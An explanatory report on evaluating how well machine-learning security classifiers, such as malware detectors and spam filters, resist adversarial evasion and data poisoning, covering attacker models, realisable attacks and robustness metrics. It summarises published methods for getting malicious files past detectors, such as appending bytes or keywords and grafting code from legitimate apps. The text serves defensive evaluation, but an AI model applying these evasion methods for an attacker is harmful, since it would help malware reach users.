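# Measuring how well machine-learning security classifiers resist adversarial manipulation

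## Learned security classifiers and the attacks they face

A security classifier is a model trained on examples to separate malicious files, messages or network traffic from legitimate ones. Malware detectors, spam filters and network intrusion detectors use such models because hand-written signatures match only threats that have already been analysed. Unlike most machine-learning models, these classifiers have adversaries who profit from their errors. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) give the example of a ransomware developer, who collects no ransom if an antivirus product stops the program. They contrast this with image recognition, the subject of most research on fooling classifiers, where real adversaries are rare.

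A classifier's resilience is the effort an attacker needs to make it fail. That effort depends on the attacker model, meaning the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and on how the classifier gets from a sample to a verdict.

### From sample to decision

A static detector examines a file, such as a Windows program attached to an email, without running it. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, acknowledges that static features are easier for attackers to manipulate. However, running every file takes time, and doing it safely requires a complex sandbox.

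Software first turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, its features. Many researchers use the scheme that Anderson and Roth (2018) released with *EMBER*, a dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows programs. Five of its eight feature groups come from parsing the file's structure. They describe the header fields, the functions the program imports from Windows libraries, the functions it exports, the sections that hold its code and data, and general properties such as size. The other three groups, which need no parsing, record how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, relate byte values to the local randomness of the file, and summarise its readable text (for instance, how many web addresses it contains). Because programs import different numbers of functions, the code hashes the names into a fixed number of slots, 1,024 for the imported functions. The scheme produces 2,351 numbers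 per file. The current version, in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), produces 2,568.

The features of an email might be the words it contains, and those of network traffic might be the sizes and timing of packets. The feature space consists of the lists of numbers that the classifier takes as input, while the problem space consists of the real files, messages or traffic. An attacker has to deliver something in the problem space, and many points in the feature space don't correspond to any working program.

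The model converts the features x into a score s(x), higher for samples that resemble the malicious training examples. The detector flags the sample if s(x) reaches a threshold t. Two rates describe the result:

- detection rate = malicious samples flagged / all malicious samples
- false positive rate = legitimate samples flagged / all legitimate samples

Lowering the threshold t raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the operator sets it according to how many false alarms are tolerable. For Anderson and Roth's model, an ensemble of decision trees, a threshold of 0.871 kept the false positive rate under 0.1% and detected about 93% of the malware. Allowing 1% false positives raised detection above 98%. These figures overstate how well the model would detect less obvious malware, since more than 40 antivirus vendors had already flagged each malicious file, and Anderson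 and Roth themselves call the dataset relatively "easy". On newer files of six types, Joyce and colleagues' baseline detected 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate.

Because malicious samples are rare, the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% false positive rate matters. Suppose 100 malicious files arrive among 10,000 legitimate ones. With 98% detection and 1% false positives, the analyst gets 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. With 93% detection and 0.1% false positives, the analyst gets 93 true alarms and 10 false ones. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because a program that never flags anything scores 99.01%, slightly more than the 98.99% of the detector with 98% detection. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists such unsuitable performance measures among ten common pitfalls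 of the field. Another is tuning the threshold on the test data, which makes the reported operating point hard to reproduce on real traffic. Choosing thresholds on a separate validation set is an easy fix.

A sample evades the classifier if it scores below the threshold t, so a vendor can make evasion harder by lowering t and accepting more false alarms. A resilience figure is therefore close to meaningless without its false positive rate.

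In a real product, the classifier may be only one stage of a pipeline. *SLIFER* (2024) describes a pipeline that starts with signature matching, followed by a neural network that takes raw bytes as input. A file goes on to an ensemble of decision trees only if the network raises no alert. An attacker has to get past every stage, so testing one stage alone understates the total effort an attack requires.

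### The families of classifier

A linear model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b. Linear spam filters were among the first classifiers that researchers showed how to evade, in 2004. A support vector machine separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training samples. With a kernel (a function that measures how similar two samples are), this boundary can be curved or flat.

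A single decision tree tests a sample's features one at a time, checking, for example, whether the file has more than five sections, until it reaches a leaf that gives the verdict. Early malware detectors often took this form. The Adobe Malware Classifier used one tree and just seven features, and it flagged 53% of the legitimate files in Anderson and Roth's test set. They could not tell whether the cause was outdated training data or a skewed collection of legitimate files. Ensembles are more reliable than single trees. A random forest grows many trees on random portions of the data and features, then averages their votes. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. Anderson and Roth's baseline is a boosted ensemble of 100 trees.

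Some neural networks take the same hand-designed features as the trees and pass them through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions. Others take the raw bytes of the file, which is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which properties of a program matter. The best-known of these, MalConv, covers roughly the first two million bytes. It maps each byte to eight learned numbers, slides a set of pattern detectors along the sequence, keeps each detector's strongest response, and computes a score from those responses.

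MalConv also takes much longer to train. Anderson and Roth trained it for ten days on two graphics processors, while the boosted trees took three hours on a laptop, plus twenty hours to compute the features. The two detected nearly the same share of malware on the test set, 92.2% for MalConv and 92.99% for the trees, at a false positive rate under 0.1%.

### Why a test set cannot stand in for an opponent

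The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to train it on part of the data and count its errors on the rest. This works as long as future samples come from the same source. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call this the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They argue that an adaptive adversary breaks it, because nobody can predict how many attacks will come or what kinds they will be.

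Test error is an average over samples that other people happened to produce. An attacker instead starts from one malicious sample and searches the variants that still work for one that scores below the detection threshold. That variant may be so unusual that nothing like it would appear in a million ordinary files. A classifier can therefore have a very low test error even when every malicious sample has an easily found variant that evades it.

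Joyce and colleagues partly tested this. They collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, flagged at first, but that several flagged on a rescan at least 30 days later. Their baseline classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are true at each detection rate, was 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the set with these files. Part of the drop occurs because the ordinary set is half malware, whereas the harder one has about 48 legitimate files for every malicious one, and precision falls as malware gets rarer even if the classifier does nothing differently. The area under the ROC curve allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the mix. It is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random legitimate one, and it still fell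 from 0.9969 to 0.9542, which means the classifier ranked a pair the wrong way round about fifteen times as often. These files had evaded other products, not this classifier, so the results show how it performs on hard samples but not how well it would resist someone trying to evade it.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data, then attacked them by rewriting or injecting bytes in malicious programs, using the detectors' outputs to guide the changes. Boosted trees and MalConv both had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.99 on the clean test set, so a buyer who looked only at that test would have had no reason to prefer either model. Their robustness scores were 0.80 for the trees and 0.18 for MalConv. This score averages the detection rate on altered malware as the number of changed bytes grows, and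 the best possible value is 1. These results hold for the manipulations tested, and other attacks could change them.

Almost any classifier can be evaded with enough changes, so measuring the effort required is more useful for comparing products than testing whether evasion is possible. The attacker is limited because the altered sample must still do its harm. Any pixel in an image can take any other colour and the result is still an image, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what a program does, and changing an arbitrary byte may crash it. Appending readable text to the end of a file also takes far less work than adding calls to system functions, so two attackers who each alter ten features may have done very different amounts of work.

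Defenders can also hope to influence how much effort an attack takes. Biggio and colleagues describe an arms race in which the attacker studies the defence and finds a way round it, the designer retrains the classifier or adds features, and the cycle repeats. A designer who simulates likely attacks before release forces the attacker to spend more time, skill and resources on each round. The classifier then lasts longer between repairs, a modest but measurable improvement.

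### Evasion and manipulation of training data

The attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a malicious sample so that a trained classifier labels it legitimate, without changing the model itself. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives malicious documents built to get past antivirus software as a typical example. It distinguishes evasion from data poisoning, in which the attacker adds samples to the training data so that the resulting model makes errors.

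Poisoning is a practical worry because many security classifiers learn from data that attackers can supply. Anyone can send email to a spam filter's users or submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures may then determine the files' labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack on spam filters that used messages padded with long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on those messages as spam began to flag legitimate email too.

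Evasion and poisoning require different measurements. In an evasion test, the attacker's budget limits the number of changes to a sample or queries to the classifier, and the model stays fixed. For poisoning, a natural budget is the share of training samples the attacker controls, and the evaluator has to retrain the model to measure the effect of each share. Evasion doesn't change the model's score on the original test set. Poisoning that degrades a model overall is usually visible in its ordinary performance figures, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen samples is much harder to detect.

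### Three questions and an order of work

In *Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) asked whether the effort an adversary needs to manipulate a machine-learning system can be quantified, whether the system's resilience can be formally modelled and evaluated, and whether the resulting numbers can be used to compare different systems. They proposed a model robustness score and tested it on classifiers that judge programs by their behaviour when run.

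Measuring an attacker's effort requires a unit, but there is no obvious way to convert between bytes, features, queries and money. A formal model must also state the attacker's abilities, since a classifier may resist someone who sees only its verdicts but fail quickly against someone who has a copy of it. In practice, comparison has probably been the weakest point. Ponte and colleagues found that earlier studies of Windows malware detectors used different data and thresholds, and anywhere from 104 samples to many thousands, so nobody could compare their results. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that every one had at least three of the ten pitfalls they had identified.

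To get a usable number, an evaluator first defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, along the lines of the framework that Biggio and colleagues proposed. The evaluator then chooses a metric, which sets what counts as failure and how to report it as the attacker is allowed more changes, and weights each kind of change by its difficulty. It makes sense to run attacks only after these choices are made. An attack may fail just because it is weak, so the evaluator also looks for certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision on a given sample. The evaluator can then use the attack results and certificates to compare classifiers at the same false positive rate and on the same data. Finally, the evaluator works out how far the score carries over to deployment, where malware and legitimate software change from month to month, the vendor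 retrains the model, and the attacker also has to deal with the rest of the product.

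## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of each attachment, so that a PDF, for example, goes to the PDF scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. After they hardened the model, changing 50 bytes fooled it in only 20%. The new model may not account for the whole improvement, because the 90% figure is for an attacker who has an exact copy of the model, while the 20% figure is for one who lacks certain secrets that the defender keeps. These figures don't show how well the new model would resist an attacker who had a copy of it.

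A resilience figure means little until the evaluator specifies the attacker. The framework from Biggio and colleagues describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the evaluator uses these to work out the best attack available to that attacker. The NIST (2025) taxonomy uses much the same headings.

### Anticipating attacks

The arms race between attackers and designers is usually reactive, meaning that designers respond only after an attack appears. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) give image spam as an example in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. In 2006 spammers began sending their text as pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers added software that extracts text from images, spammers distorted the images to defeat it, and researchers responded with classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later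 declined, though perhaps not because of the filters, since pictures also took spammers more time to make and more bandwidth to send.

The framework is meant to help designers simulate attacks before releasing a classifier. They can simulate only the attacks they think of, but a written attacker model at least lets other people see what they left out.

### The goal

Biggio and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the kind of harm. An integrity violation, such as evasion, gets malicious samples accepted. An availability violation causes so many errors that legitimate users lose access, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from the classifier. Goals also range from targeted, where the attacker needs one particular email to get through, to indiscriminate, where any malicious email getting through is enough.

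The evaluator also has to decide how far below the detection threshold t the attacker wants to score. A sample that scores just under t evades detection, but lowering t slightly would catch it. Biggio and colleagues' work on support vector machines therefore assumes an attacker who wants the lowest score possible. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) tests two kinds of attacker on Android malware. One stops as soon as the app crosses the threshold, and the other continues until the app's score is typical of legitimate apps.

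The definition of success should be equally exact. Nasr and colleagues mostly counted an attack as successful if Magika misidentified the file, and they evaded Gmail's entire pipeline only as a proof of concept. Their 90% success rate therefore doesn't measure how much malware would reach an inbox.

### The knowledge

The framework divides the attacker's knowledge into five parts:

- the training data, or some of it
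- the feature set
- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function
- the trained parameters, such as the weights of a linear model
- feedback, meaning the classifier's answers to samples that the attacker submits

Some kinds of attacker knowledge and access make others unnecessary. An attacker who knows the features, the decision function and its parameters can compute any score offline, and so gains nothing from queries or training data.

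Most studies use shorter labels. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while in a black-box attack the attacker sees only its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a stand-in model (a surrogate), attacks it with full knowledge, and then tries the resulting samples on the target. Transfer attacks are possible because samples that fool one model often fool others, even models trained on different data. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the reasons for this are still uncertain.

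Authors use these labels differently. Rosenberg and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker sees only the verdict, and grey-box if the attacker also knows the features or sees a confidence score. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, call their attacker black-box even though it knows the number, range and type of the features. Authors also treat defences differently. Pierazzi and colleagues count knowledge of any defence built into the classifier as part of perfect knowledge, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues put it in a separate category, the transparent-box attack. Going through the five parts one by one is safer than relying on a label.

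To describe the attacker's feedback, the evaluator should state the number of queries and whether the classifier returns a score or only a verdict. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that cloud security services charge for queries, and that a stream of queries from one computer may arouse suspicion.

An attacker may know some stages of a multi-stage product and not others. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) starts with an attacker who knows nothing about a layered detector, then adds knowledge of its structure and of some components. Attackers who knew more evaded the detector more effectively. The experiments cover only the stages for which usable attack tools exist, which are the signatures and the model that examines files without running them. They do not directly measure how well the stage that runs files would resist an attack aimed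 at it.

### The capability and the resulting strategy

Biggio and colleagues specify the attacker's capability in four steps:

1. whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the samples that the finished classifier receives
2. whether the attack changes the proportions of malicious and legitimate samples
3. which samples the attacker controls, and how many
4. which features the attacker can change, how far, and under what constraints

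For evasion, one sentence is usually enough for each of the first three. The attacker does not change the training data or the class proportions, and can alter any malicious sample but no legitimate ones.

The fourth, capability, takes more work to state. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks that learn which changes to make, defines capability as a finite list of modifications that preserve a program's behaviour, and gives every attack it compares the same list. Otherwise, an attack could seem cleverer only because it had more modifications to choose from.

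The evaluator also needs a reason for limiting how much the attacker can change. With images, a limit keeps the altered picture recognisable to people. Nasr and colleagues argue that this reason doesn't apply to malware, because a file with 1,000 changed bytes is still malicious if it works, and changes inside a web page's hidden comments don't affect how the page looks. They still count changed bytes, as a rough measure of difficulty and a way to compare defences. Other limits reflect how changes can weaken the attack. Larger PDFs take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines, and a heavily altered spam message may no longer persuade anyone.

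Once these assumptions are fixed, the attacker's best strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem. For a malicious sample with features x and a budget B, the attacker looks for new features x′ that

minimise s(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ B

where s is the classifier's score and d measures the amount of change. The constraints on the features apply as well.

In their experiment on malicious PDFs, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used features that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in the file. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the counts only to rise. The distance d was the number of keywords added. For a linear model, every extra copy of a keyword changes the score by that keyword's weight. The best strategy is therefore to keep adding the keyword that most lowers the score until its count reaches the maximum of 100, then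 move on to the next. (In their companion study of spam filters, where the attacker could both insert and disguise words, the solution is similar.)

An attacker with full knowledge could get nearly every malicious PDF past a linear support vector machine, set to a 0.5% false positive rate, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. That threshold is imprecise because each test set had only about 250 legitimate files, and 0.5% of 250 is about one file.

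### From numbers to working files

The PDF attack changed feature values and used one rule, that counts can only rise, in place of all the constraints a real file must meet. This shortcut is common, but features usually can't be converted directly back into a file, because many files can share the same features and some points in the feature space match no working file. Pierazzi and colleagues call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

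They argue that a realisable attack has to satisfy four kinds of constraint, and that its designer should state each of them in advance.

**Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make to the real object. For example, an attacker might be able to add code to a program but not remove any.

**Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition by a set of tests that both versions must pass. The result depends on the quality of the tests. Ponte and colleagues note that malware often detects a sandbox and suppresses its harmful behaviour there. Such a program would seem unchanged after almost any alteration, because neither version would show the harmful behaviour during the test.

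**Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is the hardest condition to automate, and some researchers have surveyed experts instead. How much it matters depends on whether anyone will inspect the object.

**Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack still works after whatever the defender does to the file before classifying it, such as deleting unused code. An attack that adds unused permissions to an Android app can preserve the app's behaviour and still fail this requirement, because simple software can find and remove those permissions.

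These constraints also make changes harder to isolate. Suppose a malicious app scores 0.7 above the threshold, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −0.8. That feature alone would put the app 0.1 below the threshold, and it would evade detection. But the code that produces the feature also needs a permission with a weight of +0.3 and a library with a weight of −0.1. The total change is −0.6, so the classifier still flags the app. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attacker, and with most software nobody can calculate them exactly beforehand. Even appending text to a Windows program changes its size and byte frequencies as well as the features that describe its text. An evaluator should therefore build the altered file and recompute all its features.

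Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results that connect the two spaces. If a real evasive file exists, an evasive change to the features must exist too. The converse holds if the attacker knows a valid way to produce every permitted change to the features, which is roughly true for image pixels but seldom for software. The first result makes it useful to check the feature space before searching for a file, because if the feature space contains no evasive point, no evasive file exists.

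That reasoning works only if the limits on the features are no stricter than those on real files, and evaluators can easily get this wrong. Sec-SVM, a hardened version of the Android malware detector DREBIN, spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features, over 50 on average. An evaluator who used the 20-feature limit from an earlier Android attack by Grosse and colleagues would probably have called Sec-SVM resilient. Pierazzi and colleagues instead copied working pieces of legitimate apps into malicious ones. They had to change more features than for the ordinary DREBIN, but one piece of code can add many features at once.

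Every altered app that their software completed evaded both detectors, and most took less than 100 seconds to alter. This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the software failed, which were about a tenth for DREBIN and a fifth for Sec-SVM when the attacker aimed just to cross the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's resilience, since the number of changed features rose much more than the attacker's work did.

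### Full or limited knowledge

The main argument for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge is that secrets leak. Pierazzi and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A classifier that resists a fully informed attacker should also resist a less informed one with the same capabilities, so the result remains valid if the model leaks. The assumption was true of Magika, because Google had published the model and Gmail was running it with the same parameters at the time of the study.

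Rosenberg and colleagues, however, argue that attackers in security rarely have such knowledge. White-box attacks can be ten times as efficient as black-box ones, so a vendor who plans for them may give up detection performance to stop an attack that nobody can carry out.

The strength of this objection depends on how much the missing knowledge would hinder the attacker. In the PDF experiment, Biggio, Corona and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the features and the algorithm but not the trained weights, and trained a surrogate on just 100 files. This attacker evaded detection only slightly less often than the fully informed one, which is good evidence that keeping the weights secret would have done very little to protect this detector. It is weaker evidence about secrecy in general, because the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's own training data, and a real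 attacker might have to guess the features too.

Sethi and colleagues report average evasion rates above 95% across ten datasets, three of them from security, for an attacker with no knowledge of the algorithm or training data. But their attacker could submit any point in the feature space that the classifier would accept, and did not have to start from a given piece of malware and keep it working. Much of the 95% may come from this freedom, so the figure shouldn't be read as the success rate of uninformed malware authors.

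An evaluator who wants to measure how much secrecy protects a classifier should change only the attacker's knowledge between runs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests a white-box attacker, who changes feature values directly, and a black-box attacker, who modifies real programs. Both are worth testing, but a difference between their success rates could come from what the attackers know or from the need to keep the modified programs working.

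Giving the attacker full knowledge doesn't guarantee a worst-case test, because the attacker still has to find the best attack. When the decision boundary is curved, the usual search methods can get stuck before they find that attack. A weak white-box attack may therefore make a classifier look more robust than a strong black-box attack would.

Nasr and colleagues defend a middle position. Security engineers already rely on small secrets, such as cryptographic keys and randomised memory addresses, and a classifier's defender could do the same. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle as long as the secret is specific and the defender can replace it, which is much easier for a key than for an entire product design. The attacker can still query the deployed system or try transfer attacks.

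On balance, assuming the attacker has full knowledge is the better default for the main result, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what attackers will find out. A second run with limited knowledge is a valuable addition because it shows how much secrecy protects the classifier. If the two results are far apart, the evaluator should say which secret the classifier relies on and how quickly the vendor could replace it.

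### An attacker statement for a malware detector

The statement below is for a detector that examines Windows programs without running them. Its numbers are examples, which evaluators should replace with figures that suit their product. Evaluators who change any entry after seeing results should report both versions.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | One fixed version of the detector. The evaluator sets its threshold on separate validation files for a 0.1% false positive rate. |
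| Goal | Indiscriminate evasion: any working malicious file scores below the threshold. In a further run, the attacker seeks the lowest score within the budget. |
| Knowledge, main run | Features, algorithm, parameters, threshold and defences. The attacker has no training data and doesn't need queries. |
| Knowledge, limited run | Features and algorithm only. The attacker has 1,000 labelled files from another source and 500 queries per attacked file, which return a verdict but no score. |
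| Influence | The attacker cannot change the training data or the proportion of malware among incoming files. |
| Samples | All malicious test files that the detector flags before alteration and that show harmful behaviour in the sandbox. The attacker alters no legitimate files. |
| Available transformations | Adding data or new sections to the file. The attacker does not remove content, rewrite code, or compress or encrypt the program. |
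| Budget | At most 100 kilobytes added per file, with further results at 1 and 10 kilobytes. |
| Preserved function | The altered file performs the same harmful actions in the sandbox as the original. A file that fails this test counts as a failed attack. |
| Plausibility | The file loads without errors. Its size and number of sections stay within the range of 99% of legitimate test files. |
| Preprocessing | The file still evades after the product's normal clean-up steps and after removal of any data beyond the last section. |
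| Side effects | The evaluator computes all features again from the finished file. |
| Strategy | The attacker minimises the detector's score, or the surrogate's score in the limited run, within all these limits. |
| Outside the test | Poisoning, signature matching and detectors that run the file. |

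## Scoring resistance as the attacker's budget grows

The attacker statement for the Windows detector requires results at 1, 10 and 100 kilobytes of added data. Results at a single budget would be simpler to report but could easily mislead. One detector might flag 90% of the altered files at 1 kilobyte and none at 10, while another flags 80% at 1 kilobyte and 70% at 100. Most published resilience scores reduce such results to one number, and different scores lose different information.

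### From one sample's effort to a curve

The minimum evasion effort of a malicious sample is the smallest amount of change that gets it past the classifier. If s is the classifier's score, t the detection threshold, and c(x′, x) the amount of change between the original features x and the altered features x′, then the effort is

e(x) = min c(x′, x) subject to s(x′) < t

When each feature records whether a word occurs in an email, c is usually the number of words that the attacker adds or disguises. A sample that the classifier already misses has an effort of zero. A sample has infinite effort if no permitted change gets it past the classifier.

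A fully informed attacker with budget B can get a sample through if its effort is B or less. The share of malicious samples that the classifier still flags is therefore

D(B) = malicious samples with e(x) > B / all malicious samples

A security evaluation curve plots the detection rate D(B) against the attacker's budget B. It starts at D(0), the ordinary detection rate, and never rises, because an attacker allowed four changes can still make any attack that needs only three.

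The attack success rate uses only one point on this curve, so it doesn't measure resistance at smaller or larger budgets. It equals 1 − D(B) if the evaluator counts every malicious sample, and 1 − D(B)/D(0) if the evaluator counts only those the classifier flagged before the attack. If detection drops from 80% to 40%, the two formulas give 60% and 50%, so a success rate is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated.

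One budget may be enough when the attack is all or nothing. Biggio and colleagues tested an identity check that combines a face match with a fingerprint match, where an impostor either has a copy of one trait or doesn't. When set to accept 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, 10% of those with a copied face and about 70% of those with a copied fingerprint. These figures assume perfect copies, an assumption that may be too pessimistic. With files and emails, the attacker can make small or large changes, so any single budget needs a justification.

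Real measurements differ from these definitions in two ways. First, a sample's true minimum effort may be unknown. For classifiers with curved boundaries, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, search step by step for the closest version that evades, but such a search can get stuck before finding it. They therefore run the search from both the malicious sample and the nearest legitimate one, and keep the better result. Any effort found this way is an upper limit on the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one and may make the classifier look more resistant than it is.

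The second is that attackers often have to work on a surrogate classifier. A sample altered just enough to cross the surrogate's boundary will rarely cross the target's. Zhang and colleagues' curves therefore assume an attacker who spends the whole budget pushing the score as low as possible. The curve can still rise in places, since an extra change that helps the attacker against the surrogate may hurt against the target.

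The same kind of curve works for poisoning. Biggio and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector this way, varying the attacker's share of the training data from 0 to 50%. They stopped at 50% because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the data.

### Eight spam filters with nearly the same clean score

Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment shows how much a curve can add to an ordinary test. In the experiment, a hypothetical designer must choose between two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression (which fits its weights so that the score gives a probability of spam). The designer must also decide how many words the filter should use.

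The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. Biggio and colleagues trained on the first 10,000 emails in order of arrival and tested on the next 10,000. They ranked the words in the training emails by how much each one helps to tell spam from legitimate email, then kept the top 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 as features. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. They trained two kinds of classifier at each of the four vocabulary sizes, which gave eight models.

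The attacker knows the vocabulary, the weights and the threshold, and can insert or disguise up to n words in each spam message. As with the linear PDF detector, the attacker's best strategy is to make the n changes that lower the score most, so the results show the worst case under these rules. Biggio and colleagues changed the feature lists directly and did not test whether people would still respond to the altered messages.

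They did not plot the detection rate at one threshold. Their measure is the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates f between 0 and 10%:

AUC₁₀ = ∫ TPR(f) df, from f = 0 to f = 0.1

where TPR(f) is the detection rate at the threshold that gives false positive rate f. A perfect filter scores 0.1 and random guessing scores 0.005. They chose this range because losing a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam message through. The attack is the same for every threshold, since it always seeks the lowest score, so one set of altered emails is enough to compute the whole area.

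Without an attack, all eight models performed very similarly. Their scores fell at very different rates as n grew, and all reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words. A score of zero means that the filter catches no spam, even at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate email. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every budget, and choosing it would have sacrificed almost no ordinary accuracy.

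This is strong evidence that a clean test can miss large differences in resilience, but much weaker evidence that logistic regression is generally more resilient. The experiment used one collection and one split of the data, so it doesn't show how much the curves would vary by chance. The two kinds of classifier were also trained differently, and only the support vector machine was tuned by cross-validation. The area gives equal weight to every false positive rate up to 10%, but a mail provider would probably run its filter well below 1%, where the models might rank differently.

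### Why even weights can help

Two linear models can agree on a sample and still differ in how easily an attacker can change their verdicts. Suppose that detectors A and B both give a malicious sample a score of +4, and both flag scores above 0. The attacker can remove five features from the sample, and each removal lowers the score as follows:

| Feature removed | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
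| 1 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.2 |

The five reductions add up to 6 for both detectors. But removing feature 1 takes detector A's score straight to −0.5, and the sample evades. Detector B's score falls to 2.8, 1.6, 0.4 and finally −0.8, so the attacker needs four removals. (This count treats every removal as equally hard, which a cost-weighted metric would not.)

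Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, derive a general result that explains the difference. When features range from 0 to 1, changing K of them can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. This sum is never more than K times the largest weight, written max|w|. The minimum effort therefore satisfies

e(x) ≥ (s(x) − t) / max|w|

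For detector A, the right-hand side is 4/4.5, or 0.89, so the attacker needs at least one change. For detector B, it is 4/1.2, or 3.33, so the attacker needs at least four. Reducing the largest weight raises the minimum number of changes, as long as it doesn't bring the sample's score closer to the threshold.

Demontis and colleagues used this idea to design Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded with code from legitimate apps. Sec-SVM is an ordinary linear support vector machine except that training caps every weight. Demontis's team compared it with the original detector, DREBIN, on 121,329 legitimate and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than DREBIN at a 1% false positive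 rate.

Against a fully informed attacker, DREBIN's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but 15/2 is 7.5. Even that ratio is rough, because it would have been 5 if DREBIN had reached 60% after three changes, and it would probably differ at another detection level. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in DREBIN and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

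Demontis and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the classifier's weights and makes malicious apps resemble legitimate ones. This attack was less efficient, but after many changes the features of the two kinds of app became very similar. They conclude that no learning method could accurately tell the apps apart at that point. With a large enough attack budget, resistance therefore depends mainly on the choice of features, and better training can do little to improve it.

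### Weight evenness and hardness of evasion

Researchers have tried to measure this property of linear models without running any attack. Weight evenness, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, uses only the weights. Let d be the number of features, and let Fₖ be the share of the total absolute weight that the k largest weights hold. Then

E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d)]

E is 1 if all the weights are equal in size and 0 if one feature has all the weight. If the five features in the example are the only ones, detector A's shares are 0.75, 0.83, 0.92, 0.96 and 1. They add up to 4.46, which gives an evenness of 0.27. Detector B's evenness is 1.

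Hardness of evasion is the average minimum effort over all malicious samples:

H = mean of e(x)

This measure takes longer to compute than evenness because the evaluator has to attack every sample. Evenness would be a useful shortcut if the two measures agreed, so Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and compared the two measures across them. The correlation was almost zero. They found this surprising and suggest the reason is that evenness contains no information about the data.

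In the example, if detector B's operator raises the threshold from 0 to 3 to reduce false alarms, the sample's score of +4 is only 1 above it, and a single removal is enough to evade detection. B's evenness is still 1 because its weights haven't changed. The formula also doesn't account for the sign of each weight or whether the attacker can change the feature. With PDFs, the attacker can add keywords but not easily remove them, so a large positive weight on a keyword typical of malware doesn't help the attacker, yet it lowers evenness like any other large weight.

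These findings are consistent with Demontis and colleagues' results. Their training method capped the weights and kept the detection rate high, whereas small random training sets probably produced most of the differences between Zhang and colleagues' 200 classifiers. Evenly distributed weights can be a good design goal, but a high evenness score is poor evidence that a given classifier is hard to evade.

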